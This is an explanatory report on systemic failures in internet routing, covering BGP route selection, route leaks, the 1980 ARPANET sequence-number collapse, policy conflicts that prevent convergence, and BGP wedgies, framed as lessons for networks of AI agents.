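# Systemic failures among rule-following components: internet routing incidents and their lessons for networks of AI agents

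## How internet routing works, and what it means for a component to follow the rules

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately owned networks, and nobody runs the whole. The networks are joined by machines called routers, which choose where to send each packet of data by applying fixed rules to messages from neighbouring routers. Since 1980, networks built this way have broken down many times, and in some of the worst cases most of the machines involved were doing what their instructions required. Such a breakdown is a systemic failure, meaning harm to a whole network that arises from how its parts interact and goes well beyond any initial fault. The same problem now arises when many AI agents with different owners interact. These agents are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. Judging whether every part of a network "followed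 the rules" requires knowing what the rules are and who sets them.

### Networks, prefixes and messages

An autonomous system (AS) is a network or group of networks with a single routing policy and its own number, such as AS 7007. Internet providers, cloud companies, universities and government agencies such as the US Department of Agriculture have them. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), a yearly review from the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, counted about 77,900 autonomous systems in January 2026. About 66,500 are at the edge of the internet, and the other 11,400 carry traffic for other systems.

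Each AS announces blocks of addresses, called prefixes, that others can reach through it. The prefix 192.0.2.0/24 covers the 256 addresses that share their first 24 bits, and a /23 covers twice as many. The same review counted about 1,050,000 prefixes under IPv4, the older of the two address systems. Prefixes can overlap. When a /24 lies inside an announced /20, for example, a router sends each packet by the most specific prefix that matches its destination, a rule called longest-prefix matching. If a network announces a small block inside another network's larger one, every router that accepts the announcement will therefore send traffic for the small block toward that network, however good the route to the larger block is.

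The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) carries these announcements between autonomous systems. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006), the Internet Engineering Task Force standard that engineers call RFC 4271, defines the base version in use today. An announcement offers a route to a prefix and includes the AS path, a list of the autonomous systems the route runs through. Each network adds its own number to the path before passing the route on. A router that finds its own network's number in the path should discard the route, because using it could send packets in a loop.

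A router can withdraw a route it has announced by sending an explicit withdrawal, by announcing a new route for the same prefix, or by closing the connection to its neighbour, which cancels every route the two had announced to each other. After the first full exchange, routers send only changes, and BGP has no periodic refresh. APNIC notes that if an overloaded router drops a message from its queue, it can get out of sync with the network and keep announcing "ghost" routes to places that nobody can reach any more.

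### How a router chooses

A router often holds several routes to the same prefix, from different neighbours, and selects one by applying criteria in a fixed order. It first compares local preference, a number that the network's operators assign to each route. The highest number wins, regardless of path length. How operators choose the number is, in the words of Rekhter and colleagues, "a local matter". If routes tie on local preference, the router prefers the one that passes through the fewest autonomous systems. More tie-breaks follow, including the internal distance to the point where traffic leaves the network. The last two select the lowest router identifier and then the lowest neighbour address, which are arbitrary criteria but ensure that the procedure always ends with one route.

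A teaching page from the University of Virginia describes an example with four networks. AS 4 owns a prefix and has links to AS 2 and AS 3. AS 2 and AS 3 are linked to each other, and AS 1 is linked to both. AS 4 announces the prefix to AS 2, but its operators filter the announcement to AS 3, so AS 3 cannot use its direct link to AS 4 to reach the prefix. AS 2 selects the only route it has and announces the path 2-4 to AS 1 and AS 3. AS 3 selects that route and announces 3-2-4 to AS 1. AS 1 now has two routes, and its operators have given routes from AS 2 a local preference of 100 and routes from AS 3 a local preference of 101, so its router selects the longer path, 3-2-4.

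Suppose next that the link between AS 2 and AS 3 breaks (the Virginia example does not cover this). The connection closes and AS 3 loses its only route, so it sends AS 1 a withdrawal. Until the withdrawal arrives, AS 1 keeps sending packets to AS 3, which drops them, even though both routers are following their rules. When it arrives, AS 1 switches to the route 2-4, which it had stored, and if its operators' export policy allows, it announces 1-2-4 to AS 3. AS 3 selects this route, and every network can reach the prefix again.

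Convergence is the process by which routers settle on a stable set of routes after a change. A set of routes is stable when no router has an available route that it prefers to the one it is using. Settling takes time, partly because the specification suggests waiting 30 seconds between successive announcements about the same destination to the same outside neighbour, to limit the volume of messages. BGP does not guarantee that routers will settle at all. When local preferences conflict, routers can switch back and forth endlessly or get stuck in a stable state that nobody intended, which engineers call a BGP wedgie.

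### Customers, peers, providers and the route leak

Operators write most of their policies for financial reasons. A customer pays a provider to connect it to the rest of the internet, while peers exchange traffic between their own customers, usually without payment. A route through a customer brings in revenue and a route through a provider costs money, so operators set local preference accordingly. *On Inferring and Characterizing Internet Routing Policies* found that, in practice, networks rank routes from customers above those from peers and providers, and typically rank peers above providers.

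The same interests decide which routes a network announces to whom. Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, in *Route Leak Prevention and Detection Using Roles in UPDATE and OPEN Messages*, state the export rule exactly:

| Source of the route | Announce to customers? | Announce to peers? | Announce to providers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself, or one of its customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A peer | Yes | No | No |
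| A provider | Yes | No | No |

"Yes" means that a network may announce the route but doesn't have to. If every network follows the rule, an announcement climbs from customer to provider, crosses at most one link between peers, and then only descends. Engineers call the rule valley-free because an announcement never goes down to a customer and then up again. *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (Gao and Rexford, 2001) uses these commercial relations to set guidelines under which each network can choose its own policy without consulting the others, and routing can still be stable.

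A route leak breaks this pattern. *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks* (RFC 7908; Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues, 2016) defines a route leak as "the propagation of routing announcement(s) beyond their intended scope". That scope is the one intended by the receiver, the sender or a network earlier on the path, and it usually depends on which networks are customers of which. The definition therefore depends on intentions that BGP messages do not carry.

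The four-network example shows the difficulty. If AS 1 is a small company that buys its connection from both AS 2 and AS 3, then announcing 1-2-4 to AS 3 after the link breaks is a leak, because it passes one provider's route to another and offers to carry traffic between two much larger networks. If AS 3 is instead a customer of AS 1, the same message is an ordinary paid service. The gap in AS 1's export filter might also have gone unnoticed for years, because while the link between AS 2 and AS 3 was up, AS 1's selected path ran through both neighbours and each discarded it under the loop check.

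In this example, AS 3 uses the leaked route because it has no other. Sriram and colleagues explain that providers often choose a leaked route even when they have an alternative, because the leak comes from a customer and local preference ranks customer routes first. The packets may still arrive, but late, or the small network in the middle may drop them because it lacks capacity.

Sriram and colleagues sort leaks into six types. Four are breaches of the export rule that differ only in whether the leaked route came from a provider or a peer, and whether it was passed to a provider or a peer. In another type, a network strips the path from a route and announces the prefix as if it were its own. This is a form of misorigination, often called a hijack, in which a network announces a prefix that belongs to someone else, by mistake or on purpose. Checks on a route's origin can catch a misorigination,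 but catching a leak with a genuine origin requires a check on the path. In the remaining type, a network leaks small internal prefixes, which other networks prefer because of longest-prefix matching. In August 2014 two networks, AS 701 and AS 705, leaked about 22,000 of these at once.

### A rule outside the protocol

BGP as defined in RFC 4271 does not enforce the export rule. It has no field for "customer" or "provider", and a router running it cannot distinguish a leak from a legitimate route unless an operator has written a filter to do so.

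In the first version of the protocol, described in Lougheed and Rekhter (1989), *A Border Gateway Protocol (BGP)*, each router opened a connection by declaring whether its neighbour was above, below or level with it in the hierarchy. If the two routers' declarations conflicted, the connection closed. Each announcement also recorded whether it had gone up, down or sideways at every step. The document did not ban valleys, but a router would have had the information to enforce a ban. Later versions dropped these relations, and Rekhter and colleagues list the removal among the changes without giving a reason.

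In 2022, Azimov and colleagues revived the idea in an optional extension. Two neighbours declare their roles when they connect, and a mark on each route records that from then on it may go only to customers. A router that supports the extension can reject a leak by itself. Few networks use it. In *BGP Role model*, Herdes, Xygkou and Zhang searched three months of messages from the thousands of networks that connect directly to Cloudflare, a large content-delivery company, and by August 2026 had found 67 networks that set the mark. The count leaves out networks that do not connect to Cloudflare, so the true number is higher, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher for the extension to be in common use. In nearly all networks, the export rule exists only in filters that staff write and maintain by hand.

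### Three senses of compliance

So "this component complied" can mean at least three things, and a router or network may comply in one sense but not another.

*Compliance with the specification* means doing what RFC 4271 and its extensions require. The specification leaves the ranking of routes and the choice of what to export almost entirely to the router's owner, so a router that leaks a million routes in well-formed messages still complies. The specification is also imprecise in places. RFC 4271 says that networks "should" avoid unstable routes and rapid changes of route, but that putting numbers on "unstable" and "rapid" will require experience.

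*Compliance with the owner's policy* means doing what the network's operators intended. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and colleagues, 2026), a draft replacement for RFC 4271, defines import policy as the local policy that governs which incoming routes a router considers, and export policy as the local policy that governs which routes it announces. Barring software faults, a router follows its configuration as written. If whoever wrote the configuration left out a line, the router still follows it, but the network doesn't comply with its owner's policy. Outsiders can rarely check for this kind of compliance. Operators' policies are so little known that Gill, Schapira and Goldberg had to survey about 100 operators directly for *A Survey of Interdomain Routing Policies*.

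*Compliance with community norms* means doing what other operators expect of a responsible network. Operators are expected to follow the valley-free rule and to filter incoming announcements. Lecture slides from Princeton University give the example of refusing a prefix that your customer does not own. Operators are also expected to limit their own announcements, since every extra prefix takes up memory in other people's routers. No authority enforces these norms. APNIC describes an "extensive reliance on enlightened self-interest" and warns that BGP will not damp bad behaviour and may well amplify it. Breaches are easy to overlook because they are often omissions. For example, a provider that accepts a customer's leak has usually just not written a filter.

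In the version of the AS 1 leak where AS 1 is the small customer, all four networks conformed to the specification. AS 1 broke the export norm and almost certainly its owner's policy, since few companies want to carry other people's traffic for free. AS 3 neglected the norm of filtering, though it may have done exactly what its owner wanted by accepting whatever its customers announced. So "every component complied" is true of the specification, but false of the norms and almost certainly false of the owners' policies.

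A router can also fail the other way round. Herdes and colleagues discovered that two of the largest carriers, GTT and Arelion, were deleting the new only-to-customers mark from routes they forwarded, although the extension requires networks to preserve it and RFC 4271 requires a router to pass on marks of this class even when it does not recognise them. Both companies confirmed that they did so deliberately, as a defence adopted after earlier incidents with faulty messages. Their routers obeyed the owners' policy and broke the specification. (Arelion changed its configuration after the researchers got in touch.)

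This report uses these three categories, which no standard defines, to analyze the cases that follow. It applies all three tests to each case.

### In what sense routers are not agents

A router has no goals. Given the routes in its memory, its configuration and the state of its links, its decision procedure yields one result, which the router installs. Engineers use figures of speech when they say that routers "prefer" or "learn" routes and "trust" their neighbours. The "autonomous" in "autonomous system" refers to the independence of the organisations that run the networks.

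A router also has no model of other routers. When AS 3 selected the route through AS 1, the procedure did not assess whether AS 1 had the capacity to carry the traffic, or why a small customer would suddenly offer a path to a distant network. A router cannot question a rule either. It can refuse a route or close a connection only where the specification or an operator's filter provides for that. BGP has messages for opening a connection, keeping it alive, updating routes and reporting errors, but none for asking another router whether a well-formed route makes sense.

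The people who configure routers have goals, and these often conflict. According to the University of Virginia page, a network may want to avoid carrying traffic that nobody pays it to carry, yet want others to carry its own for free. Operators can guess at each other's motives, telephone a neighbouring network, or decide that a policy was a mistake. This takes them minutes or days, while their routers act on the old configuration within seconds. The routers themselves have no motives that could help explain a routing failure. An AI agent, by contrast, works towards a goal and may be able to anticipate what others will do or object to an instruction.

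## The ARPANET collapse of 1980

On 27 October 1980 the ARPANET, a US Defense Department research network and the predecessor of the internet, stopped working. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on October 27th* puts the outage at four hours and calls it the first major network crash. The case is simpler than any involving BGP because one company, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), designed the routing system, wrote the software and maintained the network, so there were no separate owners whose policies could conflict. The network's nodes, called Interface Message Processors (IMPs), served as routers and were all of one make. The main account is *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (RFC 789) by Rosen (1981), a BBN engineer who had helped to design the routing system.

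### How an IMP decided which update was newer

Unlike a BGP router, which tells its neighbours which routes it has chosen, an IMP reported which neighbours it could reach and the average delay on the line to each. Every IMP received every other IMP's reports and computed its own routes from them, a method called link-state routing. It works only if all nodes hold the same information. McQuillan, Rosen and colleagues warned in the October 1978 design report, *ARPANET Routing Algorithm Improvements*, that even one lost update could send packets round a lasting loop.

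The designers therefore chose to deliver updates by flooding. An IMP sent each new update to all its neighbours, and every IMP that accepted the update sent it to all of its own neighbours, including the one it came from. The returning copy served as a receipt. If none arrived within about 100 milliseconds, the sender sent the update again. An update normally reached the whole network in about 100 milliseconds.

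Flooding stops only if nodes can recognise an update that they have already seen or that a newer one has replaced. Each update therefore carried a six-bit sequence number, from 0 to 63. The originating IMP raised the number by one for each new update and went back to 0 after 63. Since the numbers wrap around, a larger number does not always mean a newer update. The IMPs treated update *n* as later than update *m* if and only if one of these conditions held:

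- (a) *n* > *m* and *n* − *m* ≤ 32
- (b) *n* < *m* and *m* − *n* > 32

This ordering is circular, like a clock face with positions numbered 0 to 63. Update *n* is later than update *m* if it is 1 to 31 steps ahead of *m* on the circle. If they are 32 steps apart, the larger number counts as later. Update 0 is later than update 63, for example, because it is one step ahead. An IMP accepted and relayed an update only if it was later than the last one it had accepted from the same origin.

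The rule works as long as all of an IMP's circulating updates have numbers close together, so the designers limited each IMP to twelve updates a minute. At that rate an IMP needs more than two and a half minutes to get halfway round the circle, and its old updates should have disappeared well before then. Each IMP also had to send at least one update a minute. If an IMP went a full minute without receiving a later update from another IMP, it would accept any number from it, so that the two could resynchronize after losing contact.

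### Three updates out of one

When BBN's staff examined copies of the memory of several IMPs, they found nearly all the buffers full of routing updates waiting for processing. All the updates came from IMP 50, and their numbers ran 8, 40, 44, 8, 40, 44, over and over. The definition of "later" explains the pattern:

| Last update accepted | Update that arrives | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
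| 8 | 40 | 40 > 8, and 40 − 8 = 32 | 40 is later, by (a) |
| 40 | 44 | 44 > 40, and 44 − 40 = 4 | 44 is later, by (a) |
| 44 | 8 | 8 < 44, and 44 − 8 = 36 | 8 is later, by (b) |

An IMP that held 8 accepted 40 and sent it to all its neighbours. It did the same with 44, and then with 8 again. Every IMP that followed the rule kept all three updates moving, and nothing in the rule could stop this. Even a new update from IMP 50 would have failed to stop it, because no number is later than both 8 and 40. The numbers later than 8 run from 9 to 40, and the numbers later than 40 run from 41 to 63 and then wrap around to 7.

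The puzzle was how 8 and 40 could exist at the same time. IMP 50 should have needed two or three minutes, and 31 updates in between, to get from one to the other. The staff first suspected that its clock was running ten or a hundred times too fast. Then they wrote the numbers in binary:

- 44 is 101100
- 40 is 101000
- 8 is 001000

In binary, each number has one fewer 1 than the number above it, and the three updates were otherwise identical. Rosen concluded that probably only update 44 was real, and that a faulty machine had twice dropped a bit from its number. The evidence is circumstantial but good. IMP 29, a direct neighbour of IMP 50, was dropping bits that day, and IMP 50 had trouble communicating with it just before the outage. Update 8 could also have gained bits to become 40 and 44, but that kind of fault was much rarer. Rosen does not settle which of the two machines corrupted the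 number.

The cycle needed all three updates, 8, 40 and 44. Malis (2024), in *early networking*, a thread on an internet history mailing list, remembers a simpler version, in which one flipped bit put two updates exactly half the number space apart and these "kept chasing each other". That fits 8 and 40, but under the rule, exactly one of any two different numbers is later, so 40 would have replaced 8 everywhere and the flooding would have stopped.

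### Why the checks missed it

Each update packet carried a checksum, a value computed from the packet's contents that let the receiver detect a bit lost on the line between two IMPs. Because memory was scarce, an IMP stored the contents in its tables instead of keeping a copy of the packet, and rebuilt the packet if it had to send it again. If a bit was lost from the tables, the rebuilt packet contained the wrong number and a checksum that matched it.

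BBN could have protected the tables by computing a checksum at every access. Its engineers thought this would take too much processor time or memory for a problem they expected about once a year (this was the first in a year and a half). The hardware also had a parity check, which should detect single lost bits, but the staff had turned it off because most of its alarms were false and each one halted the machine until someone went to the site to restart it.

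The limit of twelve updates a minute did not help either, because it applied only to generating updates, not to relaying them. IMP 50 was off the network during the outage and generated none.

The designers had already considered a similar failure. McQuillan and colleagues examined a rule under which an IMP would reset its stored number for any node it could no longer reach. They realised that if the network split in two, a stray update from the far side could circle among three IMPs indefinitely, because each would have forgotten it by the time it returned. They rejected the rule and put an age limit on updates instead. The limit counted the time an update spent in an IMP's tables but excluded travel time, which was usually a tenth of a second. In 1980 the three updates never stopped travelling, and a "later" one always arrived long before the one-minute limit was reached.

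### An hour to diagnose, several more to repair

Routing updates had high priority, so the IMPs used most of their processor time and buffer space on the three copies. That alone would have slowed the network, but a second rule made things much worse. Neighbouring IMPs tested the line between them by exchanging short greetings. An overloaded IMP had no free buffers to receive them, and after a while its software declared the line down. The test worked as designed, and as a result IMPs across the country took healthy lines out of service.

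BBN's staff dialled into machines around the country and found them running but cut off from each other. They restarted several IMPs in their own building, which cleared the machines' memory. Each worked well until they reconnected it to the network. A restarted IMP had no record of any update from IMP 50, so it accepted the first one a neighbour sent and joined the cycle. Restarting every IMP at once would have ended the outage immediately, but the staff had no way to do that.

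Within an hour, the operators found that they could fix the problem by patching the IMPs to ignore all updates from IMP 50. Sending a patch to every node normally took minutes, but this time it took hours because most IMPs had no staff on site and the operators could reach them only through the network they were trying to repair. Operators faced the same difficulty in later outages.

In the MIT doctoral thesis *Network Layer Protocols With Byzantine Robustness*, Perlman (1988) adds that the staff had to load the patched software into the nodes one at a time and afterwards reload each with the original program. Perlman still considers them very lucky, because the network was fairly small, one patch worked on every IMP, and the people repairing the system had designed it. In a network with equipment from many makers, someone would have to obtain the source code of every version and find a person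 who understood each well enough to write a patch.

### A narrow fix and a general one

BBN's immediate fix was to change "≤" to "<" in condition (a). Neither 8 nor 40 is then later than the other, so the same three updates would stop replacing one another in a cycle. Update 44 replaces 40, 8 replaces 44, and nothing replaces 8.

Rosen warned that the change could not rule out related problems, as the following example shows. If a faulty machine had sent update 44 once with one bit missing, as 36 (100100), and once with two other bits missing, as 8, the updates would have circulated just as before, because under the amended rule 36 is later than 8, 44 is later than 36, and 8 is later than 44. This would take three lost bits instead of two, which is less likely but still possible in a machine that is dropping bits.

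Rosen wanted a more general safeguard because high-priority processes other than routing might also run out of control, for different reasons. He proposed that each IMP should detect when any such process was using too much of the machine, and then put itself into a state from which the control centre could restart it remotely. With this safeguard, all the IMPs would still have stopped in 1980, but the staff could have restarted them much sooner. The proposal depends on an alarm that rarely goes off by mistake, and BBN had just had to give up its parity check because it raised too many false alarms.

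Later designers changed the numbering. *Reliable broadcast of information in a wide area network*, a patent by Perlman, Varghese and Lauck assigned to the Digital Equipment Corporation, describes a linear ordering in which the larger number is always newer. Three numbers cannot form a cycle in which each is larger than the one before, so the failure of 1980 cannot occur. When a router runs out of numbers, it sends a special packet that clears its old updates from the network, then starts again from zero. Routers also reduce each update's remaining lifetime both when they receive it and while they store it, so an update that keeps moving still expires.

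These details mattered beyond the ARPANET because, according to Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Brief history of link-state routing technology*, its protocol was the starting point for all other link-state protocols. One of them is OSPF, which many organisations use to route traffic inside their own networks.

### Which components complied

Not every component complied in the ARPANET collapse, because at least one IMP broke the specification by sending out numbers that IMP 50 had never assigned to that update. The other IMPs followed both the specification and BBN's policy throughout, and they kept the failure going for hours after IMP 50 had left the network. The test of community norms hardly applies, since a single company ran everything. BBN's staff contributed to the failure by deciding to leave the tables without full protection and to turn off the parity check.

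Rosen, who had helped to design the system, concluded that "the routing code was working correctly" and that the routes it produced were correct and consistent. This is an accurate description of the code, because the three updates had the same contents and an IMP would compute the same routes from any of them. But the rule that the code followed was supposed to get all IMPs to agree on the latest update, and it made agreement impossible while these three numbers were in circulation.

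Perlman attributes the weakness to the routing algorithm itself. A *self-stabilizing* algorithm returns to correct operation once any malfunctioning nodes have been disconnected, whatever those nodes did beforehand. The ARPANET's original routing algorithm was self-stabilizing, but its replacement was not. This is compatible with the code having worked as designed, since code can conform perfectly to a design that cannot recover from a fault.

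*Fast and compact self-stabilizing verification, computation, and fault detection of an MST* (2015) also describes the healthy nodes in this crash as "contaminated", and says they generated wrong updates of their own. In Rosen's account, they instead relayed copies of one update whose contents were fine, and the amount of work harmed them.

This made it hard to say which machine was to blame. Every update in the buffers was labeled as coming from IMP 50, which was enough to design the patch. But IMP 50 was no longer on the network, and IMP 29 may have corrupted the sequence numbers. Perlman points out that a saboteur could exploit the same weakness by injecting a few bad packets and leaving before anyone diagnosed the problem.

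## Routing policies that make sense locally and conflict globally

The ARPANET collapse involved at least one faulty machine, but BGP can fail even when every router works, every message is accurate and every configuration reflects what its operator wanted. This happens when the networks' policies cannot all be satisfied at once. The routers may then switch between routes forever or settle on routes that nobody intended.

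Varadhan, Govindan and Estrin (1996) showed in *Persistent Route Oscillations in Inter-Domain Routing* that BGP can fail to converge under some combinations of network preferences, contrary to what engineers widely believed in the mid-1990s. They described three connected networks that keep changing their routes to one destination although no link fails and nobody edits a configuration. The oscillation occurs whatever routes the networks start with and however fast their messages travel. The researchers reproduced it in a laboratory with publicly available BGP software. During the oscillation, packets may circle among the three networks, because each router can change its route just before a packet arrives.

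### The stable paths problem

Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, turned the question into a mathematical one by setting aside messages and timing. They asked whether there is any set of routes from which no network would switch. BGP selects routes to each prefix separately, so it is enough to consider one destination. An instance of the problem has three parts:

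- *A graph.* The nodes are networks and the edges are links between them. Node 0, the origin, is the destination.
- *Permitted paths.* Each node *v* has a set of paths to the origin that the import and export filters along the way allow. No path visits a node twice. The empty path, which means having no route, is always permitted.
- *Rankings.* Each node *v* has a function λ<sub>v</sub> that gives every permitted path a number, and a higher number means a more preferred path. The empty path ranks lowest. Two paths may tie only if they begin with the same link, since a router hears only one route at a time from each neighbour and never has to compare them.

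A path assignment π gives each node *v* one permitted path, π(*v*). The choices for *v* are the permitted paths that consist of *v* followed by a neighbour's current path. The assignment is *stable* if every node has the highest-ranked of its choices, or the empty path if it has no choices. A stable assignment is a solution to the problem, though not necessarily the best outcome for the network as a whole.

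An instance may have one solution, several or none. Even if a solution exists, the routers may not find it. *BGP Stability is Precarious* (2011) calls an instance *safe* if the nodes eventually reach a stable assignment from any starting point and in any order of updates.

### Three networks that cannot settle

*Stable Policy Routing with Provider Independence* (Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan, 2005) gives a compact version of the 1996 example. Networks 1, 3 and 2 are arranged clockwise around the origin. Each has a direct link to the origin but prefers to reach it through its clockwise neighbour, and filters rule out all other paths.

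| Network | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1-3-0 | 1-0 |
| 2 | 2-1-0 | 2-0 |
| 3 | 3-2-0 | 3-0 |

To see that no assignment is stable, note first that the direct paths are always available, so no network would settle for having no route. Network 1 can use 1-3-0 only while network 3 uses 3-0. Since 1-3-0 is its first choice, it will use that path whenever it can. The same reasoning applies to the others, so any stable assignment must satisfy three conditions:

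- Network 1 takes its indirect path if and only if network 3 takes its direct path.
- Network 2 takes its indirect path if and only if network 1 takes its direct path.
- Network 3 takes its indirect path if and only if network 2 takes its direct path.

Suppose that network 1 takes its direct path. Then network 2 takes its indirect path and network 3 takes its direct path, so network 1 must take its indirect path, which contradicts the assumption. Suppose instead that network 1 takes its indirect path. Then network 2 takes its direct path and network 3 takes its indirect path, so network 1 must take its direct path, which is again a contradiction. These are the only two cases, so no stable assignment exists.

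The routers therefore never stop. One possible sequence is:

| Event | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1-0 | 2-1-0 | 3-0 |
| Network 1 switches to its first choice, which breaks 2-1-0 | 1-3-0 | 2-0 | 3-0 |
| Network 3 switches to its first choice, which breaks 1-3-0 | 1-0 | 2-0 | 3-2-0 |
| Network 2 switches to its first choice, which breaks 3-2-0 | 1-0 | 2-1-0 | 3-0 |

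The last row is the same as the first. Each network has to do the opposite of its neighbour, which is impossible for three networks in a ring but possible for two. If network 1 prefers 1-2-0 to 1-0 and network 2 prefers 2-1-0 to 2-0, there are two solutions, and timing determines which one the routers reach. Gao and Rexford point out that the routers may reach neither if both networks keep switching at the same moment. More generally, Sami, Schapira and Zohar proved in *Searching for Stability in Interdomain Routing* (2009) that any set of networks with two stable outcomes can also oscillate persistently.

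In the three-network ring, "every component complied" can be true in all three senses. The specification leaves rankings to each network's owner, and the routers apply their owners' rankings as written. The networks can also follow the export rule. Suppose the origin is a customer of all three networks, and the three are peers. Each then announces a customer's route to its peers, which the rule allows. The rule also excludes longer paths such as 2-1-3-0, because network 1 may not pass one peer's route to another. Networks don't usually prefer a peer's route to a customer's, but an operator might do so if, for example, its own link to the customer is slow.

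There is also no good way to choose which network to blame. Any one of the three could stop the oscillation by reversing its ranking, so each could say that the other two were equally able to fix the problem.

### Dispute wheels

Griffin and colleagues generalised the ring to a structure they call a *dispute wheel*. It consists of nodes *u*<sub>0</sub>, *u*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u*<sub>k−1</sub> in a circle. Each node *u*<sub>i</sub> has a spoke, which is a path *Q*<sub>i</sub> to the origin, and a rim path *R*<sub>i</sub> to the next node on the circle. Both the spoke *Q*<sub>i</sub> and the longer path *R*<sub>i</sub>*Q*<sub>i+1</sub>, which follows the rim and then the next node's spoke, must be permitted at *u*<sub>i</sub>, and the longer path must rank at least as high:

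λ(*R*<sub>i</sub>*Q*<sub>i+1</sub>) ≥ λ(*Q*<sub>i</sub>) for every *i*, using the ranking of node *u*<sub>i</sub>.

In other words, every node on the circle ranks the route to the origin through the next node's spoke at least as high as the route through its own. In the example above, the spokes are the direct links and the rim is made up of the links between the three networks.

Griffin and colleagues proved that an instance without a dispute wheel has exactly one solution, that a simplified model of BGP always converges to it, and that convergence is still guaranteed after any set of links fails. To prove that a solution exists, they build one outward from the origin. At each step, they look for a node whose best remaining path leads straight into the settled part, and fix that node's path. If the procedure gets stuck, every node next to the settled part prefers a path that first runs through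 other unsettled nodes. That path enters the settled part through another node, which also prefers a path through unsettled nodes, and so on. Since there are finitely many nodes, one must eventually recur, and the resulting cycle is a dispute wheel. Link failures cannot create a wheel because they only remove paths.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because some systems with a dispute wheel still converge. Feamster and colleagues prove a partial converse by defining a narrower structure, the dispute ring, and showing that a system containing one is not safe if networks may filter routes as they like.

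Varadhan and colleagues suggested a public registry where policies could be collected and checked in advance. However, many operators keep their policies secret, and the check itself can be computationally hard. Griffin and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given set of networks and policies has a stable solution is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check but nobody knows a method of finding one that is fast in every case. They proved this by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into routing. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause holds, where each clause offers three alternatives. Each variable becomes a pair of networks with two stable solutions, one representing true and the other false. Each clause becomes a group of networks that has no stable solution on its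 own and settles only if at least one of the clause's three alternatives is true. The whole system then has a stable solution exactly when the formula can be satisfied. This result is about the worst case, and real networks may be easier to check.

Detecting a conflict while it is happening is also hard. Routers can suppress a route that changes too often, but this only slows the oscillation and gives operators little help in finding the cause, since a policy conflict looks the same to them as an unstable router or a defective network card. Griffin and colleagues describe an extension that would add to each route a history of the changes that led to it. A cycle in the history would reveal the conflict and the networks involved, but the extension would require a change to BGP itself.

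### How one failed link can remove the only solution

A system can be stable for years and contain a dispute wheel that matters only after a failure. Griffin and colleagues illustrate this with a system they call BAD BACKUP, which adds a fourth network to the ring:

| Network | Permitted paths, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1-3-0, 1-0 |
| 2 | 2-1-0, 2-0 |
| 3 | 3-4-2-0, 3-0 |
| 4 | 4-0, 4-2-0, 4-3-0 |

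While the link between network 4 and the origin works, there is only one solution. Network 4 uses that link. Network 3 cannot get its first choice, which requires network 4 to route through network 2, so it uses 3-0. Network 1 then uses 1-3-0, and network 2 takes 2-0 because 2-1-0 is unavailable.

Now the link between network 4 and the origin fails. Network 4 switches to 4-2-0, which makes 3-4-2-0 available to network 3. Network 3 then takes its indirect path exactly when network 2 takes its direct one, as in the three-network ring, so no stable assignment of routes exists. All four networks still have a physical path to the origin. Networks 1 and 2 keep changing their routes endlessly because of a failed link that neither owns or uses, although their operators have changed nothing.

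### The BGP wedgie

With a wedgie, the routers do settle, but on the wrong solution. *BGP Wedgies* (RFC 4264; Griffin and Huston, 2005) describes a company, AS 1, that buys its main connection from AS 4 and a backup from AS 2. AS 2 is a customer of AS 3, and AS 3 and AS 4 are peers. (These are not the four networks of the earlier Virginia example.) AS 1 wants traffic to arrive over the backup only if the primary link is down. It therefore tags the routes it announces to AS 2 with a *community*, a label whose meaning the two networks have agreed on. The label marks the route as a last resort, so AS 2 gives it a lower local preference than routes from its provider, AS 3.

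| State of the primary link | AS 2's route | AS 3's route | AS 4's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, before the failure | 2-3-4-1 | 3-4-1 | 4-1 |
| Down | 2-1 | 3-2-1 | 4-3-2-1 |
| Working again | 2-1 | 3-2-1 | 4-1 |

When the primary link fails, AS 4 withdraws its route, AS 3 passes the withdrawal on, and AS 2 switches to its direct backup link, as AS 1 planned. AS 2 announces this route to AS 3, which announces it to AS 4. When the primary link recovers, AS 4 switches back to it and announces 4-1 to AS 3. But AS 3 now has a route from a customer, AS 2, and ranks it above the one from its peer, AS 4. AS 3 therefore keeps 3-2-1 and sends AS 2 no alternative to the backup, so traffic from both AS 2 and AS 3 continues to use it.

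This is the two-network disagreement again, in which AS 2 prefers routes through AS 3 and AS 3 prefers routes through AS 2. Both outcomes are stable, and a brief failure can move the system from the intended one to the other. The system can also settle into the unintended outcome without any failure, if AS 1 first connects by announcing its routes to AS 2 before announcing them to AS 4.

To repair the wedgie, AS 1 has to take down its connection to AS 2, even though it is working and carrying traffic. AS 3 then loses its customer route, selects 3-4-1 and announces it to AS 2. When AS 1 restores the backup connection, AS 2 already has a route it prefers.

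Nobody can see the whole cause from inside one network. AS 1's operators can see traffic arriving on the wrong link, but not how AS 3 ranks its routes. AS 3's operators see an ordinary customer route, because the label went only to AS 2. AS 2 has done what its customer asked. Griffin and Huston conclude that no single administrator has enough local information to find the cause or work out the repair. That seems too strong for this small example, since AS 1's operators can see the symptom and might try resetting the backup, but it holds for larger wedgies.

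One of these arises when AS 1 uses both links to balance its load. Half of its addresses have AS 5, a customer of AS 4, as the primary route and AS 2 as the backup, and the other half have the reverse. If the link between AS 3 and AS 4, which does not involve AS 1, fails and returns, both halves can become wedged. Traffic from AS 3's side then always arrives through AS 2, and traffic from AS 4's side through AS 5. Griffin's talk to network operators, *BGP Wedgies, and how to avoid them* (2018), showed that this arrangement has four stable outcomes, one of them intended. If one half is wedged, resetting one connection can free it but wedge the other half, and resetting both can leave both halves wedged. AS 1 instead has to withdraw only the backup announcements, wait without a backup for a time it cannot calculate in advance, and then announce them again.

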